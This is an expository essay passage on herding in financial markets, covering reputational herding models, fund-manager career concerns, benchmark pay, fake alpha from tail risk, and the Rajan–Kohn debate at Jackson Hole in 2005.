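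Park and Sgroi's experiment is the most direct test of Park and Sabourian's theory. They had 230 students in Toronto, Cambridge and Warwick make 1,347 decisions about an asset worth 75, 100 or 125, while a computer added some random trades. About 70% of the decisions matched the theory. But students herded in only 18% of the cases where they should have, or 31% if a decision not to trade counts as a weak purchase because each student already owned a share. They acted as contrarians in 62% of the cases where they should have, or 77% if decisions not to trade are counted the same way. A U-shaped signal made a student only about six percentage points more likely to herd. Even students with plainly good signals, who should always have bought, became less willing to buy as the price rose.

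In 2014 Cipriani and Guarino tried to estimate how much herding goes on in a real market by fitting a model based on Avery and Zemsky's to the 1995 trading record of one stock on the New York Stock Exchange. According to Park and Sgroi's summary, herding accounted for about 4% of the stock's price movements. The estimate depends on the model and may not hold for other stocks or years. But it agrees with the laboratory results, and together they suggest that informational herding is a minor force in heavily traded shares.

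The language models in the table never herded. In the first version of the study, Hansen and Lee (2025) explain that the models relied too heavily on their own signals and neglected the information in earlier trades. With a prompt that specified when herding was profitable, they herded in 47% of decisions. In *AI and Financial Stability*, Liu asks what would count as a private signal for an AI system in a real market, since almost everything it can read is public. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) also cites a study in which language models copied analysts' ratings in their prompts, and notes that nobody has tested which behavior dominates in live markets.

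At the Atlanta Fed's May 2026 panel *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?*, the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky described a simulation in which trading converged rapidly once AI systems made up about 6% of the market. The systems were all watching the same markets in real time, so some of the convergence could be spurious herding.

### Did mortgage securities have a moving price?

The price objection is strongest for a large company's shares, which trade all day at a price everyone can see. But the mortgage securities of the years before 2008 traded rarely, and investors usually bought them new, at or near face value. Cascades can form when new shares are offered at a set price, and investors who were offered a slice of a new CDO were in much the same position.

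The price could still move, though, because a security that always sells at face value becomes more expensive when buyers accept a lower interest rate. Heavy demand could therefore make each new deal a worse bargain than the last, and a careful buyer would have noticed. But the price could adjust only between deals, not after every purchase, and many investors might buy before it changed.

It was also hard to bet against these securities. In the stock market example, Claire's bad signal affects the price because she sells. An investor who distrusted mortgage securities and owned none could decline to buy, but few others would see that. The main alternative was to buy a credit default swap, a contract that pays out if a security fails, as Paulson and Burry did. Avery and Zemsky suspected that derivatives, contracts whose value depends on another asset, would make herding and bubbles less pronounced,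 because several prices can convey more information than one. If so, the growth of these swaps should have made a cascade harder to sustain.

However, even investors who could bet against the safest tranches had little reason to. Suppose an AAA security with a face value of 100 will either pay in full or lose half its value, and the market puts the chance of a loss at 2%, so the price is 99. An analyst does her own research and puts the chance at 6%. She values the security at 97, so she can expect to gain at most 2 by betting against it, before costs. If the costs exceed that, she doesn't trade, and nobody learns what she found. Dozens of analysts could separately reach the same conclusion without moving the price.

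A moving price was therefore much weaker protection against herding in this market than in the stock market. But the analyst in this example has not herded, because she still has her doubts and hasn't bought anything. Trading costs can explain why she keeps quiet, but not why she would recommend the security or buy it for her bank. She would do so only if other people's purchases had changed her mind, or if she had something to gain from buying besides the return on the security.

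## Following others to protect a reputation

An analyst who privately doubts a popular security may still recommend it if being wrong alone would hurt her career more than being wrong with everyone else. The idea goes back at least to 1936, when Keynes wrote in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". He gave this as part of the reason more professionals didn't buy what looked like good value and hold it for the long term. Such an investor, he wrote, gets the most criticism "wherever investment funds are managed by committees or boards or banks", because his choices are bound to look eccentric and rash to his employers. If he succeeds, they become surer that he is rash, and if he does badly in the short run, which Keynes thought very likely, they show him little mercy.

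In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), Scharfstein and Stein turned this remark into a model in which managers copy one another's investments and ignore useful private information. This behavior, called reputational herding, is bad for society but rational for managers who worry about how the labor market sees them.

### Two managers and their employers

Suppose Ruth and Sam manage money for different employers and are considering the same investment. Each receives a private signal about it, which is informative if the manager is skilled and noise otherwise. Nobody knows who is skilled, including Ruth and Sam. Ruth decides first, and Sam sees her decision but not her signal. Everyone later learns whether the investment was good, even if nobody bought it, and the employers then reassess their managers' skill. The managers care only about that assessment.

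In this example, half of all managers are able, and good and bad investments are equally common. Able managers are right 80% of the time and all see the same signal, because they look at the same real evidence. The others guess, so they are right half the time.

Ruth's signal therefore has a 65% chance of being right. If she follows it and is right, her employer's estimate of the chance that she is able rises from 50% to 62%. If she is wrong, it falls to 29%. She wants to be right, so she follows her signal, and Sam can infer what it was.

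Now suppose Sam's employer expects him to follow his own signal too. The table shows how often each result would occur for each kind of pair.

| Pair | Both right | Sam right alone | Both wrong | Sam wrong alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both able | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Only Ruth able | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Only Sam able | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Neither able | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| **Chance that Sam is able, given the result** | **65%** | **53%** | **46%** | **13%** |

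The four kinds of pair are equally common, so each figure in the bottom row can be calculated from the column above it. The first column adds up to 185, and 120 of that comes from pairs in which Sam is able, so the bottom figure is 120/185, or 65%. Being right alone helps Sam's reputation less than being right with Ruth, because two able managers never disagree, so any disagreement shows that at least one of them is guessing.

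Suppose Ruth buys and Sam's signal is bad. The two signals are equally reliable, so they cancel out and the investment has an even chance of being good. If Sam declines, he will be right alone or wrong alone, and his reputation will average 33%. If he buys, his employer will assume that he had a good signal, and his reputation will average 56%, so he buys. But his employer can work this out too, so she can't keep believing that Sam follows his signal, which means that honest behavior is not an equilibrium.

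In one equilibrium, Sam always copies Ruth. His employer then learns nothing about him from his decision, so his reputation stays at 50% however the investment turns out. He doesn't dissent because his employer would conclude that he had a contrary signal, and his reputation would fall to 33% on average.

Herding doesn't improve Sam's reputation on average. If he could commit to following his signal, his reputation would also average 50%, because the times he agreed with Ruth would make up for the times he didn't. But once he has a contrary signal, acting on it would reveal bad news about himself.

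Keynes's remark is not true with these numbers, since failing conventionally leaves Sam at 46% and succeeding unconventionally leaves him at 53%. Sam copies Ruth mainly to avoid being wrong alone. But if able managers were right only 60% of the time, failing conventionally would leave him at 57% and succeeding unconventionally at 40%, and Keynes would be correct. The ranking changes when able managers are right 75% of the time. Keynes's remark fits the world he was describing, because he thought that even the best-informed people knew very little about what an investment would earn in ten years.

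### What the copying costs

If a good investment gains as much as a bad one loses, Sam's employer loses nothing when he copies Ruth, because he has an even chance of being right either way. But suppose a good investment gains 10 and a bad one loses 15. Buying on Ruth's good signal alone earns 1.25 on average. Once Sam's bad signal cancels hers out, buying loses 2.5 on average, so his employer would want him to decline, but he buys anyway.

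Herding wastes more information as more managers decide in turn. Bikhchandani and Sharma point out that everyone after Ruth copies her, so the herd starts with the second manager and depends on a single signal. In the example, they are all wrong together 35% of the time. If 100 managers pooled their signals, the able half's signals would all agree while the guessers' split roughly evenly, so it would be easy to tell what the able managers had seen. The error rate would fall to about 20%, but no further, because the able managers all make the same mistakes.

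In the cascade model, Claire copied the people ahead of her because she thought they were probably right, but Sam copies Ruth even when he expects to lose his employer's money. If bankers before 2008 behaved like Sam, they still had doubts when they bought, as the fourth premise of the argument about the crisis requires.

### Whether able managers must see the same thing

Scharfstein and Stein believed that herding in their model required able managers' signals to be correlated. In a 2000 comment with the same title as the original paper, *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that this correlation is necessary only in degenerate cases, which disappear if one of the model's numbers changes slightly.

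The symmetric example is one of these cases. Suppose able managers are still right 80% of the time but make their errors independently. Sam's employer then judges him only on whether he was right, regardless of whether he agreed with Ruth, and his reputation ends at 62% if he was right and 29% if he was wrong. If his signal contradicts Ruth's, he has an even chance of being right whether he follows her or his own signal. Both choices give him an average reputation of 45%, so he is indifferent.

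But the tie depends on good and bad investments being exactly equally common. If 60% of investments are good, then after Ruth's good signal and Sam's bad one, the chance that this one is good is back at 60%. Copying her gives Sam an average of 48% and declining gives him 42%, so he buys. If Ruth had declined, he would have followed his own signal. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that herding is certain to start in a long enough queue, whatever the initial odds.

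Without correlation between skilled managers' signals, reputational herding works much like a cascade. Earlier decisions make one outcome look more likely, and managers who want to be right choose accordingly. Correlation adds a further reason to conform, because agreement is a sign of ability and a manager who fails alongside others can share the blame.

Concern for reputation can even make herding less likely. Suppose signals are independent, good and bad investments are equally common, and a good one gains 15 while a bad one loses 10. An owner investing her own money after Ruth would buy even with a bad signal, because an even chance of gaining 15 or losing 10 is worth taking. Nobody after her would learn what her signal was. Sam is indifferent between buying and not buying, so he may as well follow his own signal and let the next manager learn from it.

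Correlation matters more when some signals are strong enough to settle the question. If signals are independent, such signals prevent a lasting reputational herd, just as they prevent a lasting cascade. But in an example from Ottaviani and Sørensen, able managers' signals are correlated, and Sam may copy Ruth even when he knows she is wrong. This is more likely if Ruth already has a good reputation, or if able managers are only slightly better informed than the rest.

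### Reputation when the price moves

So far, Ruth and Sam have paid the same price. A moving price mostly prevents informational cascades, because each trader can profit from her own signal. Dasgupta and Prat (2008) showed in *Information aggregation in financial markets with career concerns* that this protection fails if traders also care about their reputations. In their model, prices do not settle on an asset's true value even after an infinite number of trades.

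To see why, suppose an asset will be worth either 100 or 0, its price is the expected value given public information, and managers have independent signals that are right 65% of the time. The table shows results for a manager with a bad signal who arrives when the price is at various levels. The manager's employer assumes that managers follow their signals.

| Price | Expected profit from selling | Average reputation if she sells | Average reputation if she buys |
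|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | 50% | 40% |
| 90 | 7.1 | 34% | 56% |
| 99 | 0.8 | 29% | 61% |

At a price of 50, selling is better for both the trader's profit and her reputation. At 90, her signal still makes selling profitable, but the asset will probably turn out to be good and make her look foolish. At 99, selling earns almost nothing and the risk to her reputation is even greater. If she cares about her reputation at all, she will ignore her signal at some price. From then on, trades reveal no information and the price stops moving, as it can when trading is costly. If it stops at 90, there is still a 10% chance that the asset is worthless.

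Dasgupta and Prat found that the more traders care about reputation, the less information their trades can reveal. The market also becomes more liquid, meaning easier to trade in, presumably because dealers risk losing less to better-informed customers. Prices in a busy, liquid market may therefore reflect little of what traders know.

An earlier version, *Asset price dynamics when traders care about reputation* (2005), includes equilibria in which managers conform after prices have risen or fallen sharply. It also shows that owning an asset can help or harm a manager's reputation, which may keep the asset mispriced if its supply is limited. *Fund Managers' Career Concerns and Asset Price Volatility* (Guerrieri and Kondor) applies a similar idea to bonds that may default. Managers who know little about the risk of default demand a higher return when that risk is high, because a default could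 get them fired. This "reputational premium" shrinks when default looks unlikely, so bond prices swing more than the risk alone would justify.

If that applies to mortgage securities, buyers would have accepted especially low interest rates while house prices were rising. Changes in interest rates from one deal to the next would then have done even less to limit herding than it seemed.

### When managers prefer to stand out

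Sam knows no more about his ability than his employer does, but someone who privately knows she is good has a reason to show it by disagreeing with others. Trueman made this point in 1994, and Avery and Chevalier developed it in 1999.

Suppose each manager has some private evidence, either promising or unpromising, about her own ability. By Ottaviani and Sørensen's formula, herding in the original example survives as long as managers with promising evidence are less than two-thirds sure that they are able. Above that level, these managers contradict Ruth whenever their signals disagree with hers. Some managers with unpromising evidence then do the same to look promising, although they would make better decisions by following her. This equilibrium therefore produces too much dissent, whereas the herding equilibrium uses too little private information.

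Prendergast and Stole's 1996 model applies the idea to a whole career. Chevalier and Ellison summarize it in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*. Managers in the model know how precise their information is, and bold action suggests that it is precise. Young managers therefore act more boldly than their information warrants. Older ones are reluctant to change course, because doing so would suggest that their earlier information was poor.

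Effinger and Polborn reached a similar result in 2001 by assuming that an able manager is more valuable if she is the only one. Suppose Sam's employer takes his and Ruth's decisions at face value, and will reward him only if she thinks he is able and Ruth is not. If their signals are correlated and Sam's contradicts Ruth's, he has an average 33% chance of seeming to be the only able one if he dissents, and 19% if he copies her. If his signal agrees with hers, the chances are 24% and 20%, so he would contradict her whatever his signal. In a 2004 model by Levy, decision-makers contradict public information too often because they want to look able, and may refuse free advice for the same reason.

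In *Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation*, Zwiebel (1995) found that the same fear of dismissal could make some managers conventional and others bold. Suppose an employer scores managers out of 100 and fires anyone below 40. Managers who use the industry's standard method share the same luck, so the employer can remove its effect by comparing them and give each the score they deserve. A new method adds 3 points on average, but luck also adds or subtracts 20, and the employer can't tell that luck from skill.

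A manager who deserves a score of 50 will get 33 or 73 with the new method. That gives her an even chance of losing her job, so she keeps to the standard method. A manager who deserves 70 is safe even with bad luck, so she can use the better method. One who deserves 30 can keep her job only by gambling on the new method. If most managers are in the middle, most will reject a method that is plainly better. A banker who stayed out of mortgages while every rival was buying them would have been in much the same position as the first manager, with no peers whose results could show how much of hers was luck.

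### How fund companies treat the unconventional

Whether young managers are bold or timid therefore depends on what they know about themselves and what their employers reward. Other researchers have tested for reputational herding among stock analysts and newsletters, and Rajan built a related model of bankers in 1994. In a 1999 study, Chevalier and Ellison examined whether mutual fund companies punish unconventional managers.

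Chevalier and Ellison followed 453 managers who had sole charge of a growth fund, or a growth and income fund, at the start of 1992, 1993 or 1994. Counting each fund in each year separately gave them 1,320 observations. In 242 of these, the manager left or the fund closed. Of those managers, 38 went on to run more money elsewhere. Chevalier and Ellison counted the other 204 cases as terminations, though they accepted that some of these managers may have left by choice.

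The average manager had a 15.5% chance of termination each year. A risk-adjusted return ten percentage points below average raised that chance by about seven points for a manager of average age, about 44, and by fourteen points for one ten years younger.

Young managers lost more job security by trailing the market than they gained by beating it. For managers under 45, each percentage point of return below the market raised the chance of termination by about 1.7 percentage points, while each point above it lowered the chance by only 0.3. By these estimates, a bet with an even chance of beating or trailing the market by five points would raise the chance of termination by 3.5 points on average. A young manager can avoid such bets by holding something close to the whole market.

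Chevalier and Ellison then asked whether unconventional choices affected a manager's chance of losing his job, after allowing for returns. Among 35-year-olds who trailed the market, a manager whose mix of industries was one standard deviation more unusual than average was 4.5 percentage points more likely to lose his job than a conventional manager with the same return. Among those who beat the market, the estimated difference was 2.0 points, though this could be due to chance. For a 45-year-old, the estimates were 2.7 points if he trailed the market and 0.4 points if he beat it. Taking an unusual amount of risk unrelated to the market raised a 35-year-old's chance of termination by 5.5 points if he trailed the market, and had no clear effect if he beat it.

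Jeff Vinik, who ran Magellan, the largest and best-known fund at Fidelity Investments, had an experience close to what Keynes described. The press criticized him for concentrating on technology shares in 1995, when he beat 80% of growth funds, and again for moving into cash and bonds in 1996, when he trailed the market by six points. He left despite an outstanding overall record, and by November 1996 he had opened a hedge fund. The *New York Times* attributed his departure to "how he did it" rather than to his underperformance.

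Younger managers did behave more conventionally. In data for 1992 to 1995, a manager ten years younger than average held an industry mix about 11% closer to the typical fund's. Younger managers were also closer to average in how much risk they took and how strongly their funds responded to the market. Chevalier and Ellison saw this as support for Scharfstein and Stein, and for Zwiebel, but not for Prendergast and Stole. They suggested that young fund managers may learn how good they are only as their employers do, and so have no private confidence to demonstrate.

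Young managers may stay close to the average because their companies give them less freedom, rather than because they copy others, and Chevalier and Ellison could not see anyone's pay contract. Selection is a less likely explanation. If companies fire bold young managers, the survivors should tend to be more conventional, but older managers were bolder. The evidence that managers were punished for boldness is stronger than the evidence that they changed their decisions because of it.

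Fund companies may also have fired managers to keep clients rather than because they doubted the managers' ability. Investors withdraw money from funds that do badly, and Chevalier and Ellison estimated that replacing the manager cut these withdrawals by nearly half, although the estimate was less certain when they used a second statistical method. A company that thought stock-picking was pure luck could therefore still have good reason to fire a manager after a bad year.

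Results appear sooner for stock funds than for mortgage lending. Sam's employer waits to see whether the investment was good before judging him, and the fund companies had new returns to look at every month. Losses on a mortgage security might not appear for years. Suppose Sam declines a bad investment and his employer judges him while it still looks good. She will think he alone was wrong and put the chance that he is able at 13%, compared with 65% for a manager who bought. Sam may lose his job before the investment turns out to be bad.

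## Pay that depends on peers and on short-run results

Sam copied Ruth because his employer would judge him by comparing the two of them. Many employers write such a comparison into the contract, so that a manager's bonus rises when she does better than her peers or an index and falls when she does worse. Economists call this relative performance pay, and it gives her a reason to hold what others hold. Many contracts also pay her every year, before anyone can know how her investments will turn out, which gives her a reason to take risks that stay hidden for a while. Bonuses can create both incentives, but either can exist without the other. A manager who is paid relative to an index may still imitate it if her bonus arrives after ten years, and a manager who is paid every year may still gamble on a hidden risk if she has no rivals.

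### Pay compared with peers

Naik and Maug (2011), in *Herding and delegated portfolio management*, studied a risk-averse fund manager whose pay rises with her own return and falls with a benchmark's return. The benchmark may be an index or another group of investors. In the model, the benchmark investors have private information, and the manager sees their portfolio before she chooses hers.

Suppose Nina runs a $100 million fund, divided between shares and cash, and her pay is 10% of the fund's gains or losses. Based on her own research, she would put $20 million into shares. But a rival has put in $80 million, and because he may know something she doesn't, she raises her figure to $30 million. So far she is only learning from him, as Claire learned from Angela and Bob.

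Now Nina's employer adds to her pay 10% of the difference between her gain and the rival's. If shares rise 10%, her fund makes $3 million and the rival makes $8 million. She gets $0.3 million for the gain but loses $0.5 million for the shortfall, so she is down $0.2 million even though the market rose. She can avoid this loss by holding $55 million in shares, halfway between her own choice and the rival's. The same rise then pays her $0.55 million minus $0.25 million, or $0.3 million, which is what $30 million in shares would have paid her without the comparison. She holds the extra $25 million because of the comparison, not because she thinks shares are worth more.

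Her employer may still have good reasons for the contract. He can't see how hard she works, and if he pays her only for the fund's gains, she earns a bonus in every rising market whether or not she has done any research. Subtracting the rival's gain removes much of the luck they share. Bikhchandani and Sharma explain that the comparison should also discourage incompetent people from applying. Naik and Maug found that the best contract always includes some comparison. The comparison draws managers toward the benchmark, which the trustees who hire them often prefer, and sometimes leads them to ignore better information of their own. Herding of this kind may be the best an employer can do with what he can observe, though he is looking after his own profits rather than society's welfare.

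But Nina's adjustment weakens the argument about effort. At $55 million, her pay moves with the market exactly as it did before the employer added the comparison, so she has no more reason to do research. Admati and Pfleiderer (1997), in *Does It All Add Up?*, found that ordinary benchmark contracts don't make managers work harder or keep out those who know nothing. They allowed for several risky assets, while Naik and Maug's model has only one. The gap between a manager's return and the benchmark's can reveal everything relevant about what she knew when there is one risky asset, whereas many different portfolios could have produced the same gap when there are several.

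The client also gets less for his money. Suppose banks make up 30% of the index, and Nina discovers that bank shares are a bad investment and would like to hold none. If being compared with the index leads her to hold half its proportion of bank shares, she puts 15% of the fund into shares she expects to do badly. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (1996), Admati and Pfleiderer's findings suggest that such distortions can waste 20% to 50% of the value of a manager's information. The client could instead pay the manager a share of the portfolio's total value.

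Later papers have defended benchmarks. *Portfolio Performance and Agency*, by Dybvig, Farnsworth and Carpenter, shows that simple benchmarking is the best form of pay under some conditions, but that the employer must also restrict what the manager may trade, or she will undo the contract as Nina did. *Carrot and Stick*, a 2021 paper by Sotes-Paladino and Zapatero, re-examines the practical argument that a benchmark can narrow the gap when a manager wants more or less risk than her client does.

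Judging managers against an index can affect the whole market as well as one fund. Roll showed in 1992 that a manager who tries to beat an index without straying far from it will usually carry more risk than her expected return requires, because she starts from the index and keeps its faults. In Brennan's 1993 model, enough managers do this to move prices, so a share's expected return depends partly on how closely it follows the index. Devenow and Welch call his evidence mildly favorable. According to Chicago Booth's *Benchmarking fund managers' pay can lower returns and raise fees*, Kashyap, Kovrijnykh, Li and Pavlova more recently found that benchmarks become a less effective incentive when every employer uses them, because managers crowd into the same securities and push up their prices. Igan and Pinheiro (2015), in *Delegated Portfolio Management, Benchmarking, and the Effects on Financial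 Markets*, agree that clients end up worse off, but in their model prices typically become more informative.

If Nina's benchmark is an index, she would have a reason to stay close to it even if she were the only manager, so a hundred managers who all follow the same index are herding spuriously. If her benchmark is the average of her peers, their decisions do change hers, because managers' choices become part of the benchmark, as *Peer versus Pure Benchmarks in the Compensation of Mutual Fund Managers* points out.

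Comparison with peers doesn't always make managers behave more alike. The magazine strategy+business describes a contract with a base salary and a bonus for finishing in the top half of the peer group. A manager who is below the median near the end of the year loses nothing by falling to last place. Copying the leaders would keep her just as far behind them, so she is better off gambling on something different. Kapur and Timmermann, in *Relative Performance Evaluation Contracts and Asset Market Equilibrium*, found that the effect of relative pay on herding depends on whether the contract offers managers only just enough to take the job.

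### Why short horizons make people study the same thing

People who need quick results may act alike even if nobody compares them. In a 1992 model by Froot, Scharfstein and Stein, traders have to close their positions before a share's true value becomes public, so they can profit from information only if other people's trades push the price in the right direction before they close.

Suppose a share trades at 100 and is really worth 110. Several traders discover this by studying the company's debts, and all place orders to buy. The orders go through in a random sequence. The early buyers pay 103, the late ones push the price up to 106 and pay that, and everyone then has to sell at 106. Studying the debts therefore earns a trader either 3 or nothing. A trader who studies the company's patents may learn something just as valuable, but if she is the only one, no later orders push the price up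 after she buys, so she sells at about the price she paid and earns nothing.

A trader who can't wait for a company's true value to come out studies what other traders study, even if it is a poor guide to that value. If she could wait, she would do best by studying whatever the others had neglected. A trader in 2005 who had to show a profit within the year would have gained little from discovering that mortgage borrowers would default in 2007, unless other traders were about to discover it too.

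### Hidden risk and fake alpha

Alpha is the part of a return that comes from a manager's skill. An index fund gives investors the return of the US stock market for a fraction of 1% a year, so only alpha is worth a large fee. In the *Financial Times* article *Bankers' pay is deeply flawed*, Rajan (2008) argued that managers without skill often produce "fake alpha" by taking a tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss. Such a risk usually brings steady gains until the loss happens.

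Rajan's main example was the AAA tranche of a CDO, which had paid 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points more than an AAA corporate bond. The extra income was payment for the risk that the CDO would default, but a manager who told clients only the rating seemed to earn it at no extra risk. If he also borrowed nine dollars for every dollar of theirs, the extra income rose to five or six percentage points of the clients' money. Rajan compared such managers to sellers of earthquake insurance, whose judgment nobody can assess until enough time has passed for earthquakes to happen.

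Foster and Young (2007) show in *The Hedge Fund Game* that the trick requires little skill. Their fictional manager, Oz, opens a hedge fund, a largely unregulated investment pool, with $100 million of his clients' money. He sells contracts that each pay the buyer $1 million if a certain event, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market, happens within the year. The event has a 10% probability, so each contract sells for $100,000. With the $100 million and the proceeds from the sales, Oz can guarantee payment on 111 contracts.

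Leaving interest aside, the fund has a 10% chance each year of losing everything and otherwise earns 11.1%. This is a fair bet, since 90% of $111.1 million is $100 million. But if Oz charges 20% of gains, he collects $2.2 million in the first good year and never has to give it back. He has a 59% chance of five good years in a row, after which he can close the fund with a fine record. Over the five years he earns $9.6 million on average, all of it at his clients' expense. Foster and Young also include interest of 4% and the usual management fee of 2%, which bring the total to more than $19 million.

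Clients can learn very little from his record. Suppose one manager in ten can really earn 11.1% every year and the other nine are like Oz. Five good years raise the chance that a manager is skilled from 10% to only 16%.

A manager can use this method to imitate any record. To show an extra return of 3%, he needs a bet that pays off with probability 1/1.03, or about 97%. The table gives Foster and Young's figures for his chance of getting through a given number of years without a crash.

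| Fake extra return per year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |

Making him report every day instead of every year would not help, because he could split the same bet into 365 smaller ones with the same overall chance of survival.

Real managers probably use something less obvious. Foster and Young cite an example from Lo, who showed in 2001 how well a fund could seem to do by selling insurance against a fall of more than about 7% in the S&P 500. In 2004 Agarwal and Naik found that many hedge funds had returns resembling those of this strategy, though their managers may not have chosen it deliberately. Fake alpha doesn't require dishonesty, because a manager who sincerely overrates his skill has the same reasons as a con artist to take such risks.

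### Which contracts can screen out an unskilled manager

Rajan proposed holding much of a manager's bonus in escrow, a locked account, until the outcome of the risks was known. If Oz's clients pay the whole 20% at the end of five years, and only if the fund has survived, his average fee falls from $9.6 million to $8.2 million, which is still a lot of money for no skill. Young (2008), in *Investors Need More Hedge Fund Transparency*, a letter replying to Rajan's article, made the same point about a longer delay. A manager who beats the market by 5% a year, with a 5% annual chance of losing everything, has a 60% chance of collecting a bonus deferred for ten years.

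Clients could instead make Oz put his own money into the fund, but this would do little to deter him, because the bet is fair and he would lose nothing on average. If the risk worried him, he could offset it with trades elsewhere.

Foster and Young prove that any penalty for failure large enough to keep out unskilled managers who don't mind risk also keeps out all the skilled ones. Suppose Oz must put down a deposit, which he forfeits if the fund crashes within a year. He has a 90% chance of earning $2.2 million and a 10% chance of losing the deposit, so he expects to lose money if the deposit is more than $20 million. But a manager who really could earn 11.1% would make $2.2 million by investing $20 million of his own, and he can't do that while the money is in escrow. He too will refuse the job if the deposit is more than $20 million.

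The proof does not rule out that penalties could deter people who mind risk. With a deposit of $15 million, a skilled manager would still accept and Oz would still profit on average, but Oz would face a one-in-ten chance of losing the $15 million, so a cautious impostor might not apply. This only helps if honest managers can afford such deposits.

The published version of the paper, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), concludes that no pay contract based on past returns alone can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones. Clients also need to see the manager's positions and strategy. Even that may not be enough, because Foster and Young admitted in the earlier version that it is extremely hard to design a measure of risk that a manager can't get around with derivatives. Makarov and Plantin are more hopeful about contracts. In *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing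 Gambling*, they propose some that are meant to remove a manager's reason to fake alpha.

There is also evidence that paying too early does harm. Ben-David, Birru and Rossi studied more than 6,000 hedge funds from 1995 to 2016, and CAIA, an association for investment professionals, reports that a typical 20% performance fee amounted to about 50% of clients' overall profits. Clients paid fees to the funds that made money and could not subtract their losses on the others. They also often left after a loss, before a recovery could make up for the fees they had already paid. Ma, Tang and Gómez (2016), in *Portfolio Manager Compensation and Mutual Fund Performance*, found that mutual funds did better when managers' pay depended on performance, especially over longer periods, though better companies may have chosen longer contracts.

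### Rajan's warning at Jackson Hole

Oz works alone, and his fund's collapse would hurt few people besides his clients. Rajan (2005, in *The Greenspan Era*) had already explained why a whole industry might take the same tail risk at once. In August 2005, as the IMF's chief economist, he spoke to central bankers at a Jackson Hole, Wyoming, conference on Alan Greenspan's years as chairman of the Federal Reserve. He warned that recent changes in finance might have made a "catastrophic meltdown" more likely, though still improbable.

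His argument began with the bankers of the 1950s and 1960s, who earned largely fixed salaries. Regulation limited competition, so shareholders made steady profits without pushing the bankers, and a banker who seemed incompetent or dishonest risked a run by depositors. Bankers were therefore extremely conservative, and their customers had to put up with poor service.

By 2005 much of the public's money had moved to mutual funds, pension funds and hedge funds, whose managers earned more the more money they managed. Clients rushed into funds that had done well but were slow to leave those that had done badly. A good year therefore raised a manager's pay by more than a bad year reduced it, which economists call a convex reward. Suppose a manager makes a bet with even odds of beating the market by ten points, which adds $3 million to her pay, or trailing it by ten, which cuts her pay by $1 million.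 On average she gains $1 million and her clients gain nothing.

Chevalier and Ellison found the opposite pattern in young managers' job security, where trailing the market hurt more than beating it helped. A manager who faces both pressures wants to take more risk without standing out, which she can do by taking the same risks as everyone else.

The manager also prefers risks that clients can't see, because they will then mistake the extra return for a sign of skill. Rajan's example was a guarantee against a borrower's default. The manager collects a premium for it every year, her returns look no more volatile than before, and clients see the risk only if the borrower defaults.

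To see how this combines with herding, suppose a tail risk adds one percentage point to a fund's return in 95% of years and subtracts 20 points in the other 5%. The table shows how far ahead of or behind her peers a manager finishes.

| Her choice and theirs | Ordinary year | Disaster year |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the risk, they don't | +1 | −20 |
| Everyone takes it | 0 | 0 |
| They take it, she doesn't | −1 | +20 |

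The risk loses 0.05 points a year on average, so clients would be slightly better off without it. But a manager who refuses it when her peers have taken it will trail them in 19 years out of 20, and she has a 77% chance of trailing for five years running. Her clients can't see the danger she is avoiding, so they will probably think she is bad at her job. If she joins her peers, she never trails them, even in the disaster. Rajan called this herding a form of insurance.

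Each distortion therefore strengthens the other. A tail risk is much less frightening to a manager whose competitors have all taken it. As more managers take the risk, they push prices further above what the assets are worth, so prices have further to fall. Rajan (2005) adds in the accompanying paper, *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, that the managers' collective behavior can make the disaster itself more likely.

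Low interest rates make all this worse. An institution that has promised its customers 5% can keep the promise with safe bonds that pay 6%. If new safe bonds pay only 3%, it has to take more risk. Hedge fund managers who keep a share of returns also look for ways to increase those returns when rates are low. Low rates also push up asset prices, which may start the boom that others then join.

Rajan expected his audience to ask why clients didn't write better contracts. Part of his answer was that a fund's existing clients benefit when good short-run results attract new ones, because the fund's costs are spread over more money. Existing clients therefore have little reason to discourage a manager from chasing such results. They also can't do much to punish a manager who follows the herd into disaster, since he can blame the general crash and find a job at another fund. Rajan suggested requiring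 top managers to keep perhaps 10% of their pay in the assets they managed until a year after they left. By Foster and Young's reasoning, this would not deter a manager who was happy to take a fair bet, but it might restrain one who disliked risk.

### Kohn's reply

Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve, replied at the same session that Rajan had not shown any increase in the risk to the financial system as a whole (*Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper*, 2005). New instruments let investors choose how much risk to hold, so some would choose more. But if the instruments also spread losses more widely and gave borrowers more sources of funding, the system could become safer even as individual investors took more risk.

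The record up to 2005 supported Kohn. Output and inflation in industrial countries had been much steadier for twenty years, and he thought that financial innovation had probably helped. From 2001 to 2003, share prices fell unusually far and defaults rose, which he said were "surely tail events by most definitions", yet lenders kept lending. If herding had become more important, asset prices should have become more volatile, but he saw no clear upward trend in volatility over 25 years. Japan had suffered more from financial trouble than any other industrial country, and it had kept the bank-centered system that Rajan considered cautious.

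Kohn also doubted that employers would tolerate the contracts Rajan described. Most fund managers worked for large institutions that expected to be in business for decades and would suffer if their managers hid risks from clients. Many clients were professionals themselves. If pay encouraged recklessness, employers and clients had the motive and the knowledge to change it, and regulators might do worse. When Congress tried to restrain executive pay through the tax code in 1993, companies responded by handing out stock options, which many people blamed for the accounting troubles of the late 1990s.

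Kohn said that the Federal Reserve had cut interest rates precisely because businesses and investors had become too cautious. If its policy made recessions milder, risk really was lower, and higher asset prices were justified. Investors had also seen that the Federal Reserve would not protect them from every loss, since share prices had fallen heavily in 1987 and 2001 despite its help. He accepted that people might still be too complacent.

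Rajan had anticipated the argument from calm markets. He told the conference that a lack of volatility is not a lack of risk, especially when the risk is in the tail. A disaster with a 3% chance of happening each year has a better than even chance of not happening in twenty years. He also asked whether a fall in share prices was a fair test, since losses on credit might do more damage. Lenders had faced corporate defaults from 2001 to 2003, but not a nationwide fall in house prices.

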